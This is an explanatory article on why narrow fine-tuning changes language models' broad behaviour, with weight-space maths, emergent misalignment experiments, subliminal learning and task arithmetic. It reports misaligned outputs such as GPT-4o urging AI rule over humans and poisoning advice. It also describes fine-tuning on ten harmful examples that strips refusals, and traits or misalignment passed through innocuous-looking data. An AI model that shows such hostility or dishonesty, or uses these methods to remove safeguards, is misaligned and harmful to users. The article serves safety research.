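# What weight-space geometry reveals about how narrow fine-tuning changes a model's broad behaviour

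## Narrow fine-tuning and the weight space it moves through

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to fit a general-purpose language model to a particular job, such as writing code or answering a company's customers. It often also changes behaviour that developers usually expect to stay the same. A model trained on examples from one narrow subject can behave differently on subjects the examples never touch. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, call this kind of unplanned change spillover. One way to study it is through the model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Fine-tuning changes those numbers, and researchers can treat the change as a movement through space, with a length and a direction.

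### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and his colleagues discovered the best-known case of spillover by accident. They described it in February 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples, each of which paired an ordinary programming request, such as writing a function to copy a file, with code that contained a security hole. The replies did not mention the holes, and the data concerned only code.

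The team then asked the model about other things, and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports some of its answers. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the model said that AIs should enslave humans and rule the world. It suggested muffins laced with antifreeze to a user who was fed up with their husband. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful or hostile behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

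How often the fine-tuned model gives misaligned answers depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that, in the original work, 20% of answers were misaligned on 8 selected questions and 6% on 48 preregistered questions. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never gave such answers. People usually cite the 20% figure, but the 6% is probably a better guide to the model's general behaviour, and at either rate the model still answered normally most of the time. A second language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

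Two controls tested what caused the misalignment. In the first, the team kept the requests but replaced the insecure replies with secure code, and no misalignment appeared. In the second, they kept the insecure replies but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for teaching purposes. Misalignment did not appear there either, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. So learning to write vulnerable code is not enough to produce the effect. What the request implies about the reply also seems to matter, which is one reason some researchers explain the effect by the character, or persona, that the model takes on.

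The teaching control may not hold everywhere. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a much-studied open model, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the teaching version did so 4.5 to 8.0% of the time. If anything, this is the reverse of the expected result. Other work, such as *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), questions how robust emergent misalignment is at all, though that paper also reproduced it.

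### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Evidence that fine-tuning can damage a model's safety predates the discovery of emergent misalignment. Chat models are trained to refuse harmful requests, and Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* how easily fine-tuning weakens that habit. They trained two chat models for a single pass over Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers with no harmful intent. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and counted the responses that GPT-4 rated most harmful on a five-point scale. The share rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. Fine-tuning on ten deliberately harmful examples instead raised the shares to 88.8% and 50.0%, respectively.

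A model with weakened refusal helps people who ask for something harmful. The insecure-code model instead volunteered harmful responses to people who had not asked for them, and it still refused when researchers requested a napalm recipe. Rao and colleagues found the same pattern in models trained on risky financial advice, which gave harmful answers to harmless questions but showed no strong signal on a standard test made of harmful requests. Weakening refusal also seems to take less data. Ten examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, whereas The Decoder reports that 500 examples of insecure code had little effect on general behaviour and 6,000 had a strong one.

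Narrow fine-tuning can also change a model's character in ways that involve neither refusal nor malice, which can be called general drift. The standard example is again from Betley and colleagues, who called it weird generalization. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for bird names with harmless, archaic names from John James Audubon's nineteenth-century book on birds, and the model began to respond on unrelated subjects as if it were living in that century. The effect was much weaker in open models. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that two small open models trained only on archaic names took on the old-fashioned persona in at most 4.9% of answers. They did so more often when the training set also contained names still in use.

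Unintended drift also occurs in commercial training. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that was confused about the date. They traced the confusion largely to the model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, having another model write the answers removed the confusion, but deleting the examples did not. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, cite Anthropic's finding that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. This case is close to emergent misalignment, except that the data looked ordinary.

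Fine-tuning can also reduce a model's abilities, which distorts measurements of other changes. A damaged model produces confused text that a grader may mistake for malice, which is why the grading has a coherence threshold. Lost ability can also hide harm. Qi and colleagues noticed that more passes over Alpaca did not keep raising the harmfulness rate, and suggested that the overtrained models had become worse at answering harmful questions too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) counts a change as emergent misalignment only if fine-tuning caused it, both the prompt and the harmful content fall outside the training subject, and a loss of capability does not explain it, so a model trained on insecure code that then writes malware would not qualify.

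### A model as a point, a fine-tune as a displacement

Write a model's weights as one long list, $\theta = (\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n)$, with $n$ in the billions. The list gives the coordinates of a single point in a space of $n$ dimensions, called weight space, and every other version of the same model is another point in it. Fine-tuning begins at the starting model $\theta_0$ and ends at some $\theta_1$. The weight difference

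$$\Delta = \theta_1 - \theta_0$$

is the arrow from one to the other.

Training chooses the arrow by lowering a loss, a number that measures how improbable the model makes the wanted answers. For requests $x_i$ and wanted answers $y_i$ it is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

At each step, the training program computes the gradient, which is the direction in weight space that raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights in the opposite direction. The loss covers only the training examples, so no term in it keeps the model's behaviour steady on other inputs.

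Three measurements describe an arrow. Its length is $\|\Delta\| = \sqrt{\Delta_1^2 + \dots + \Delta_n^2}$, the ordinary distance formula with more terms. The cosine between two arrows $a$ and $b$,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}, \qquad a \cdot b = a_1b_1 + \dots + a_nb_n,$$

is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The projection of an arrow onto a direction is the part of it that lies along that direction, and its length is the arrow's length times the size of the cosine. A toy model with two weights that moves from (1, 2) to (4, 6) has the displacement (3, 4). That arrow has length 5, a cosine of 0.6 with the first axis, and a projection of length 3 onto it.

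These quantities matter because of how they bear on behaviour. Let $m(\theta)$ be anything measurable about the model, for instance the log-probability of a particular hostile answer to "what is your wish?". For a short enough move,

$$m(\theta_0 + \Delta) - m(\theta_0) \approx \nabla m \cdot \Delta = \|\nabla m\|\,\|\Delta\|\cos(\nabla m, \Delta),$$

where $\nabla m$ is the gradient of $m$, the direction in which $m$ rises fastest. Two fine-tunes of equal length can therefore have very different effects on the hostile answer. If the cosine is zero, the move leaves it alone, at least to this approximation.

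Researchers speak of directions in both weight space and activation space, which are easy to confuse. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations are the numbers a model computes anew for each input it processes. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, each layer passes to the next a list of 5,120 activations for every word or piece of a word, so a direction in that space has 5,120 coordinates, while a direction in the model's weight space has about 14 billion. A weight matrix $W$ connects the two spaces by turning a list of activations $x$ into a new list $Wx$.

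### Low rank and LoRA

Most of the experiments on narrow fine-tuning do not let the weights move freely. They use LoRA, a cheap method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised because retraining and storing all 175 billion weights of GPT-3 for each new task cost too much. LoRA freezes an original matrix $W_0$ of $d$ rows and $k$ columns and adds a product of two thin matrices:

$$h = W_0x + BAx,$$

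where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$. Since $B$ starts at zero, the model begins exactly where it was. The number $r$ caps the rank of the change, which is the number of independent directions needed to build everything the change can output.

A 5,120 by 5,120 matrix has 26,214,400 entries. A rank-1 adapter for it has one column and one row of 5,120 numbers each, or 10,240 in all, which is 2,560 times fewer. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could suffice on GPT-3, where the full rank was as high as 12,288.

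In a rank-1 adapter, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ is a single row $a$, so $BAx = b\,(a \cdot x)$. The adapter adds the pattern $b$ in proportion to how strongly the pattern $a$ is present in the incoming activations $x$. It does this for every input where $a \cdot x$ is not zero, whether or not that input resembles the training examples.

A rank-1 change can alter all 26 million entries of the weight matrix, because the product of $b$ and $a$ is a full-sized matrix. Rank also doesn't limit the length of the change. When Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a single rank-1 adapter, they followed earlier work in multiplying the adapter's output by a large scaling factor.

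### What "small" means, and the puzzle

An update can be small because it uses few examples, covers a short distance, or uses few directions, and it can be small in one of these ways without being small in the others. The attack on Llama-2-7b-Chat by Qi and colleagues used ten examples and five training steps, so it can hardly have moved the weights far. With the settings they report, no single weight should have moved by much more than 0.00025. But they allowed every weight in the model to change and did not restrict the update's rank. The rank-1 adapter of Rao and colleagues used thousands of examples and a large scale, but only one direction. Both updates changed the model's behaviour well outside the training data.

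Awasthi and colleagues prove, for a simplified kind of training, that keeping the weights close to their starting point does not by itself prevent spillover, because the direction in which they move also matters.

In a space this large, almost all pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular. If we take any fixed direction as the first axis and pick a random vector of length 1, the squares of its $n$ coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages $1/n$, and the vector's cosine with the first axis is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size. That is 0.014 for 5,120 dimensions and about 0.00003 for a billion. Even if a thousand separate directions in those billion dimensions governed a model's general conduct, a random move would have only about a thousandth of its length along them, so a short random move should have little effect on that conduct.

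Even the first step of fine-tuning can point slightly towards misaligned behaviour. Nadaf compared the first training step on insecure code with the direction that most raises the probability of misaligned answers, relative to aligned ones, on unrelated questions. The average cosine was 0.0192, which is almost a right angle, but a random direction scored 0.0000029, more than six thousand times less. The flaws in the code cannot fully explain this difference, since a first step on harmless chat scored slightly higher, at 0.0233.

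## How fitting a few examples changes answers to unrelated prompts

Fine-tuning changes the weights in directions chosen to fit the training examples, and the model uses the same weights to answer every other prompt. To a first approximation, a single inner product determines how much a training step on one example changes the answer to another prompt.

### One training step, seen from another prompt

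Let $f(x)$ be one number that the model outputs for an input $x$, such as its score for a particular next word, and let $\ell$ be the loss on that output. A gradient step changes the weights by

$$\Delta = -\eta\,\ell'(f(x))\,\nabla f(x),$$

where $\ell'$ is the slope of the loss and $\eta$, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the length of the step. The output on a different input $x'$ changes by about $\nabla f(x') \cdot \Delta$, which is

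$$-\eta\,\ell'(f(x))\;\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x').$$

Only the inner product at the end, called the empirical neural tangent kernel, depends on how the two inputs are related. Raising the output on $x$ also raises the output on $x'$ if the inner product is positive, lowers it if negative, and leaves it unchanged if zero.

By the same calculation, a gradient step on $x$ changes the loss on $x'$ by about $-\eta\,\nabla L(x)\cdot\nabla L(x')$. So training on $x$ lowers the loss on $x'$ when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and raises it when they point in broadly opposite directions.

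Even for unrelated prompts, part of the inner product of a language model's gradients is usually well above zero. A model scores each possible next word by multiplying a matrix by a list of final activations, called features. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) shows that the kernel is the sum of two parts, one of which is the inner product of the two inputs' features. The average cosine between the features of different samples was 0.606 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.656 in Qwen2.5-3B. Whenever the features' inner product is positive, this part of the update raises the trained word's score more than any other word's, whatever the context. Teaching a model to write a word in one place therefore pushes it slightly towards writing that word almost everywhere. The other part of the kernel, which comes from the gradients of the earlier layers, can offset this push,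 and Tomihari argues that most of the useful learning depends on this second part.

### Negative transfer and forgetting

Interference of this sort was a familiar problem long before emergent misalignment. Training one network on several tasks at once sometimes leaves it worse at a task than separate training would, which researchers call negative transfer. Tianhe Yu and colleagues, in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), blamed much of it on conflicting gradients, meaning gradients of two tasks with a negative cosine. Their method, PCGrad, takes one task's gradient $g$ and removes the part that opposes the other task's gradient $h$:

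$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g\cdot h}{\|h\|^2}\,h \qquad \text{if } g\cdot h < 0.$$

The result is perpendicular to $h$, so a short step along it barely changes the other task's loss. Yu and colleagues expected conflict between gradients to do serious damage when it coincided with high curvature and large differences in gradient size, but not by itself. High curvature makes the first-order estimate unreliable over longer steps.

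Catastrophic forgetting is the same problem when a network learns tasks in sequence. Training on a new task without the old data makes the network lose its ability to do the old ones. Several methods for avoiding this, such as orthogonal gradient descent, also project new updates away from directions that matter for old tasks.

Recent evidence suggests that the sign of the inner product matters in language models too. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) quizzed models, trained them on the questions they got wrong, and then retested them on the questions they got right. It looked at the known questions whose gradients opposed those of the new training data, and compared the most strongly opposed third with the least opposed third. Most of the forgetting was in the most strongly opposed third.

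The training method also affects how much a model forgets. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned scientific question-answering faster from worked examples than from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own answers. Training on worked examples also made it lose more of its earlier abilities.

Forgetting requires opposing gradients. Spillover is broader, because any nonzero inner product changes the output on $x'$, and the change may matter even if no one had considered a loss for $x'$.

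### A model with three weights

A small example shows why training a model on one input doesn't automatically leave its outputs on other inputs unchanged. Let $f(x) = \theta\cdot x$ with three weights, all starting at zero. We want the model to output 1 on $x_1 = (1,0,1)$ and still output 0 on $x_2 = (0,1,1)$.

In this model the gradient of the output is the input itself, so every gradient step on $x_1$ adds some multiple of $(1,0,1)$. The weights can only move along that line, and they stop when the output on $x_1$ reaches 1, at

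$$\theta = \left(\tfrac12,\,0,\,\tfrac12\right).$$

This is also the shortest update that fits the example. It moves the output on $x_2$ from 0 to ½, although $x_2$ was not in the training data.

An update that fits $x_1$ and leaves $x_2$ alone does exist. The shortest one is

$$\theta = \left(\tfrac23,\,-\tfrac13,\,\tfrac13\right),$$

which gives ⅔ + ⅓ = 1 on $x_1$ and −⅓ + ⅓ = 0 on $x_2$. Its length is about 0.816, against 0.707 for the update that spills over, so it is about 15% longer. Gradient descent on $x_1$ never reaches it, because getting there means lowering the second weight, and the loss on $x_1$ does not depend on the second weight at all.

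Penalising distance from the starting point does not help either. If we add a penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ to the squared error, the best weights are $(t,0,t)$ with $t = 1/(2+\lambda)$, which gives an output of $2t$ on $x_1$ and $t$ on $x_2$. A stronger penalty shrinks both outputs, but the unwanted change is still half the wanted one. If anything, the penalty favours the broad solution, since that is the shorter of the two. Adding $x_2$ to the training data with a target of 0 would work, but that requires knowing in advance which other outputs to protect.

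### A lower bound on spillover

Awasthi and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem. They measure spillover as half the average squared change in the model's outputs on another population of inputs. Their definitions for a model with a single output are as follows.

The gradients at the fine-tuning examples span a set of directions in weight space, the fine-tuning tangent space $T$. In the toy model it is the line through $(1,0,1)$. Tangent-space overlap, $\gamma$, measures how much movement within $T$ must disturb the other population:

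$$\gamma^2 = \min_{v\in T}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[(\nabla f(x')\cdot v)^2\big]}{\|v\|^2}.$$

In words, take the direction in $T$ that disturbs the other outputs least, and ask how much they change, on average, for a move of length 1. The theorem then gives

$$\text{spillover} \;\ge\; c\left(\frac{\gamma\,\|r\|}{\sigma}\right)^2,$$

where $r$ lists the model's initial errors on the fine-tuning examples, $\sigma$ is the largest change in the outputs on those examples that a move of length 1 can cause, and $c$ is a constant.

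The proof starts from the fact that every gradient step is a combination of gradients at the fine-tuning examples, so the weights' total movement stays close to $T$ as long as those gradients change little during training. Removing the errors $r$ requires moving the weights a distance of at least roughly $\|r\|/\sigma$, and moving that far within $T$ must change the other outputs by at least $\gamma$ times the distance. The rest of the proof shows that the approximation errors caused by changing gradients shrink faster than the main term as the edit gets smaller. Awasthi and colleagues showed that training has side effects using the fact that weights stay close to their starting point, which theorists had mostly used to show that training succeeds.

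For the toy model, $\gamma^2 = ½$, $\|r\| = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 2$. With $c = ½$, the right constant for a linear model, the bound is ⅛. The actual spillover is half the square of ½, which is also ⅛.

To test the theorem, the team trained small models on 5,000 samples from two populations, A and B. They then fine-tuned each model on up to 100 examples from A with altered targets and measured how much its outputs on B changed. The inputs from each population lay near a six-dimensional subspace of an 80-dimensional space, and the team varied how many dimensions the two subspaces shared. With 32 fine-tuning examples, the average squared change in a linear model's outputs on B rose from 0.0026 when the subspaces shared no dimensions to 0.1555 when they shared all six. In a model with one attention layer, it rose from 0.0062 to 0.1493. The attention model fitted B well when fine-tuned on both populations,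 so the changes on B did not occur just because B was hard to learn. Penalizing distance from the starting weights reduced the changes substantially, but they were still large when the subspaces overlapped heavily.

A further experiment tested whether spillover falls on inputs that resemble the fine-tuning examples. Spillover grew as B's inputs were spread out around a fixed mean, farther from them. This rules out closeness as a general predictor, but the design makes the result less surprising. In a linear model, doubling an input doubles the effect of any weight change on its output, so a population of larger inputs is bound to show more spillover.

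In language models, some kinds of similarity to the training data predict where misalignment spreads. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built twelve harmful datasets by crossing three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each dataset and tested it on all twelve. Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts that shared the training data's task than to prompts that shared its topic. On this pattern, training a model on bad medical advice would misalign its financial advice more than its medical summaries. This fits the idea that the spread depends on similarity in how the model produces its answers, though Askin and colleagues did not measure gradients.

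### How far the theorem reaches

The bound assumes squared loss, few examples and nearly linear training. Awasthi and colleagues tested it only on small models, and say a more detailed study is needed to confirm it for real language models. The number of examples is probably the biggest obstacle. More data can only lower $\gamma$, because $\gamma$ depends on the least disturbing direction in $T$ and each new example adds a direction.

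A low value of $\gamma$ is no evidence that a fine-tune is safe, as the toy model shows. If we add a second training example, $x_3 = (1,0,0)$, with a target of 0, the tangent space contains $(1,0,0)$. This direction has no effect on the output for $x_2$, so $\gamma$ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. But the shortest update that fits both examples is $(0,0,1)$, which moves the output on $x_2$ by 1, twice as far as before.

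Fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment usually uses thousands of examples, and a language model has a separate output for every vocabulary entry at every position in the text. For 6,000 code samples of 100 tokens each and a vocabulary of 50,000, that makes 30 billion outputs, more than the number of weights in a 14-billion-parameter model. The theorem assumes far fewer outputs than weights, so it does not directly apply to such a fine-tune. It also concerns only the size of the change, so it does not explain why training on insecure code would make a model hostile rather than change it in some other way.

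Work on model editing, which rewrites single facts stored in a model, offers some indirect support at a larger scale. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) found that, across 10,000 edits to LLaMA and GPT-J, the edits most likely to succeed also did the most damage to unrelated knowledge. This is partly expected, since a failed edit may have changed little in the model.

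### Subliminal learning

In one setting, the first-order account predicts what form the spillover takes as well as that it occurs. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's traits from data with no apparent connection to them, an effect they named subliminal learning. For example, they told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student was a copy of the same starting model without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student tended to name the teacher's. Students also picked up misalignment from misaligned teachers through numbers, code or written reasoning.

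Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about why this happens, which Zhang and Chen (2026) restate in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*. Suppose that teacher and student both start at $\theta_0$ and that the teacher then moves by $\Delta_T$. Let $J$ be the matrix whose rows are the gradients, at $\theta_0$, of the outputs that the student will copy. To first order, the teacher's outputs have changed by $J\Delta_T$. One gradient step that reduces the squared gap between the student's outputs and the teacher's moves the student by $\delta = \eta J^\top J\Delta_T$, and so

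$$\delta\cdot\Delta_T = \eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2 \ge 0.$$

A sum of squares cannot be negative, so the student's first step never points away from the teacher's displacement, $\Delta_T$. The step points partly along $\Delta_T$ unless what the teacher learned had no effect on the copied outputs. If the teacher acquired its trait in one small gradient step, then $\Delta_T$ is the direction that lowers the loss for that trait, and the student's step also lowers that loss, whatever the copied outputs are about.

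The square appears because the two models share a starting point. If the student started elsewhere, its gradients would form a different matrix, and the gap it was trained to close would include every other difference between the two models. The inner product could then have either sign.

The guarantee covers only the first step, and real training takes many. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested what happens after that step in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra ones with no meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match its three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student then classified real digits with 55% accuracy, compared with 10%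 for guessing. The cosine between the student's training gradient and the gradient for digit classification averaged only 0.0075, but it was positive on 78% of steps.

Kitkana and Arora then ran gradient surgery in reverse, removing the part of the student's gradient that pointed towards better digit classification whenever the two gradients agreed. Accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. A penalty that kept the student's extra outputs close to their original values, and faded out during training, only reduced accuracy to 49%. The drop to 10% is good evidence that a tiny but persistent alignment can cause a large change, at least in a small network. It also makes the cosine of about 0.02 that Nadaf measured on the first step of insecure-code training look less negligible.

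Transfer has limits even in small networks. Zhang and Chen found that the student improves as the teacher moves farther from their shared start, up to a point, and then gets worse because the gradients at the start are no longer a good guide. The copied outputs must also reflect what the teacher learned. In another of their experiments, a teacher learned to confuse trousers with sandals, while the student copied only its answers about digits. A narrow network passed on about 41% of the confusion, and two convolutional networks passed on almost none. Widening the narrow network reduced the transfer.

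### When subliminal learning fails

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between different base models, as one would expect from the theorem, and some later work has found the same. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a Qwen model to count letters with 97.6% accuracy, then fine-tuned students on its answers to unrelated instructions. A student with the same Qwen base model got better at counting letters. A Nemotron student scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control and 9.8% for Nemotron without this training.

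However, the shared start is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used number lists to pass animal preferences between small Pythia models that differed in their initial weights, the order of their training data, or both. For each condition, they counted the students that preferred the animal more than every control student did, and measured by how much those students' preference exceeded that of their own controls.

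| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer also occurred without a shared start, but it was usually much weaker. This is compatible with the theorem, which gives a sufficient but not a necessary condition for transfer. Some of the signal may have little to do with weight geometry. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random at the same frequencies, 40–92% of the same-model transfer remained in Pythia, compared with 5–36% in a second family of models, OLMo. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also raises the possibility that teacher and student need similar internal structures,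 and that a shared start is only the most reliable way to get them.

The advantage of sharing a starting model also depends on how the student learns. Tang and colleagues had students write their own text and match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. Preferences transferred between different models, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. Removing the animal names from the probabilities sharply reduced transfer, so a large part of the signal was not well hidden. Askin and colleagues used a related method with a teacher and student that shared a starting model. The teacher scored only the words the student had chosen, and misalignment transferred more strongly than it did through ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers.

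Researchers also disagree about whether subliminal learning depends on LoRA. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Lawrence Feng (2026) replied in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data* that transfer also occurs at very low ranks and under full fine-tuning if training is tuned properly. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer under full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, so the claim that it requires LoRA looks wrong.

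Nief and colleagues' other main finding is that the effect is fragile, which is harder to dismiss. They fine-tuned a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, using a system prompt (the standing instruction before a conversation) that called the student ChatGPT. When they tested the student with the same prompt, up to 97.9% of its answers mentioned wolves. At the same rank, this fell to 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt, below the 8.9% for the model before fine-tuning. The first-order formula allows for this, since changing the system prompt changes the input $x'$ and therefore its gradient, but the size of the difference would have been hard to guess from the theorem.

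The theorem also does not explain why some traits transfer and others do not. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on the models' activations. Telling the teacher to love an animal has much the same effect as adding a single fixed vector to its activations, and the student learns a similar vector during fine-tuning. Cancelling the student's vector removed more than half of the acquired preference. For four animals, adding the vector to a model that had not been fine-tuned did not produce the preference, and none of those four preferences transferred through the teacher's numbers.

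Blank and colleagues also reported that the effect requires an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales the step for each weight, and does not appear with plain gradient descent. Tang and colleagues, however, produced it with plain gradient descent by using a much higher learning rate, so a theorem about plain gradient steps may still explain the effect.

The effects of individual training steps also have to accumulate. Most demonstrations use tens of thousands of examples, and *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) attributes this to errors that are almost invisible in any one gradient but come to dominate over many steps. The accumulated signal can be simple. When Nief and colleagues broke the trained adapters down into their component directions and kept only the largest, that one direction reproduced most of the acquired preference at ranks below 64.

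## Adding, subtracting and merging weight changes

Researchers can represent a fine-tune as a list of the differences it makes to a model's weights. They can then store, rescale or reverse that list, or add it to another, without further training. These operations test how far a direction in weight space corresponds to one kind of behaviour. If the correspondence were exact, fine-tuning on a narrow task would change only the behaviour it targeted.

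### Task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the name task vector to the weight difference $\Delta$, usually written $\tau$ when someone uses it to edit a model. The edited model has the weights

$$\theta_0 + \lambda\tau.$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the fine-tuned model, and $\lambda = 1/2$ gives the point halfway between the starting model and the fine-tuned one. A negative $\lambda$ moves the starting model's weights in the opposite direction. To combine several tasks, one adds their vectors and then scales the sum.

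The best-known experiment uses subtraction to make a model less toxic. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a 2019 language model, on online comments that raters had found highly toxic. They then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model's weights, generated a thousand texts and used a classifier to count the toxic ones. To check for general damage, they measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next word, on Wikipedia text.

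| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxicity vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size added | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to raise the loss on toxic comments | 0.0% | above 10¹⁰ |

The random vector is the most informative control. It moved the weights just as far as the toxicity vector but had no measurable effect, so the drop in toxicity depended on the toxicity vector's direction. Directly raising the loss on toxic comments also removed the toxicity, but only by making the model unusable. Perplexity is a coarse check, though, and would probably miss a change in how the model discusses, for example, the groups that toxic comments tend to attack.

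The result has not carried over cleanly to larger models. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) found that in Llama-2-7B, subtracting a plain toxicity vector could not effectively reduce toxicity without harming reasoning and general knowledge. It attributed this to a component that the toxicity vector shared with the vectors of seven unrelated fine-tunes, on material such as physics books and Roman novels. Subtracting only the part unique to the toxicity vector worked better. A task vector can therefore contain much that is unrelated to its task.

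Addition worked well in image models. Ilharco and colleagues tested it on CLIP, a family of models that match images to text, using eight classification tasks such as recognising car models, handwritten digits and satellite scenes. Models with two task vectors added kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two models fine-tuned separately, and the best model with all eight added kept 91.2%. The vectors of different tasks were close to perpendicular, except where the tasks were similar, as with two kinds of digit recognition. Ilharco and colleagues suggested that being nearly perpendicular is why the vectors interfere so little when added.

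Combining vectors can also help when a task has no labelled data. To classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews, the team took a vector for Amazon sentiment, added one from language modelling on Yelp text and subtracted one from language modelling on Amazon text. With a small T5 language model, this gave 89.9% accuracy, compared with 88.6% for the Amazon classifier alone and 91.1% for a model trained on labelled Yelp reviews.

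### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, worked out what a model must be like for this arithmetic to succeed. Let $D_t$ be the set of inputs that belong to task $t$, with no input belonging to two tasks. A model has the property they call weight disentanglement if, over some range of scaling factors $\alpha_t$,

$$f\Big(x;\ \theta_0 + \sum_t \alpha_t\tau_t\Big) = \begin{cases} f(x;\ \theta_0 + \alpha_t\tau_t) & \text{if } x \in D_t,\\ f(x;\ \theta_0) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to no task.}\end{cases}$$

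The merged model must behave as if only vector $t$ were present when the input comes from task $t$, and exactly like the starting model when the input comes from none of the merged tasks.

For a single fine-tune, the upper line is trivially true, so the definition only requires the lower line, which says that adding $\tau$ changes nothing on inputs outside the task. A narrow fine-tune must meet this condition to stay narrow, so spillover is a failure of weight disentanglement. Emergent misalignment is a striking example, where $D$ is the set of programming requests and $x$ is a question about the model's wishes.

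To measure how nearly a model satisfies the definition, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues used a disentanglement error for pairs of tasks,

$$\xi(\alpha_1,\alpha_2) = \sum_{t=1}^{2}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_t}\Big[\operatorname{dist}\big(f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_t\tau_t),\ f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_1\tau_1+\alpha_2\tau_2)\big)\Big],$$

where dist is 1 if the two models choose different labels and 0 otherwise. If $\alpha_1 = 0$, the error is just the share of task 1's inputs on which adding vector 2 to the starting model changes the answer, which is spillover from task 2 to task 1. But the error covers only the inputs of the two chosen tasks, and it ignores any shift too small to change the chosen label. A low value is weak evidence about everything else the model might be asked.

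In CLIP, the error was small near the starting model and grew once the scaling factors passed 1. The property seems to come from pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned randomly initialised models instead, the smallest model scored 48.5% on single tasks, but adding the eight vectors gave 5.5%, about the same as the untrained model.

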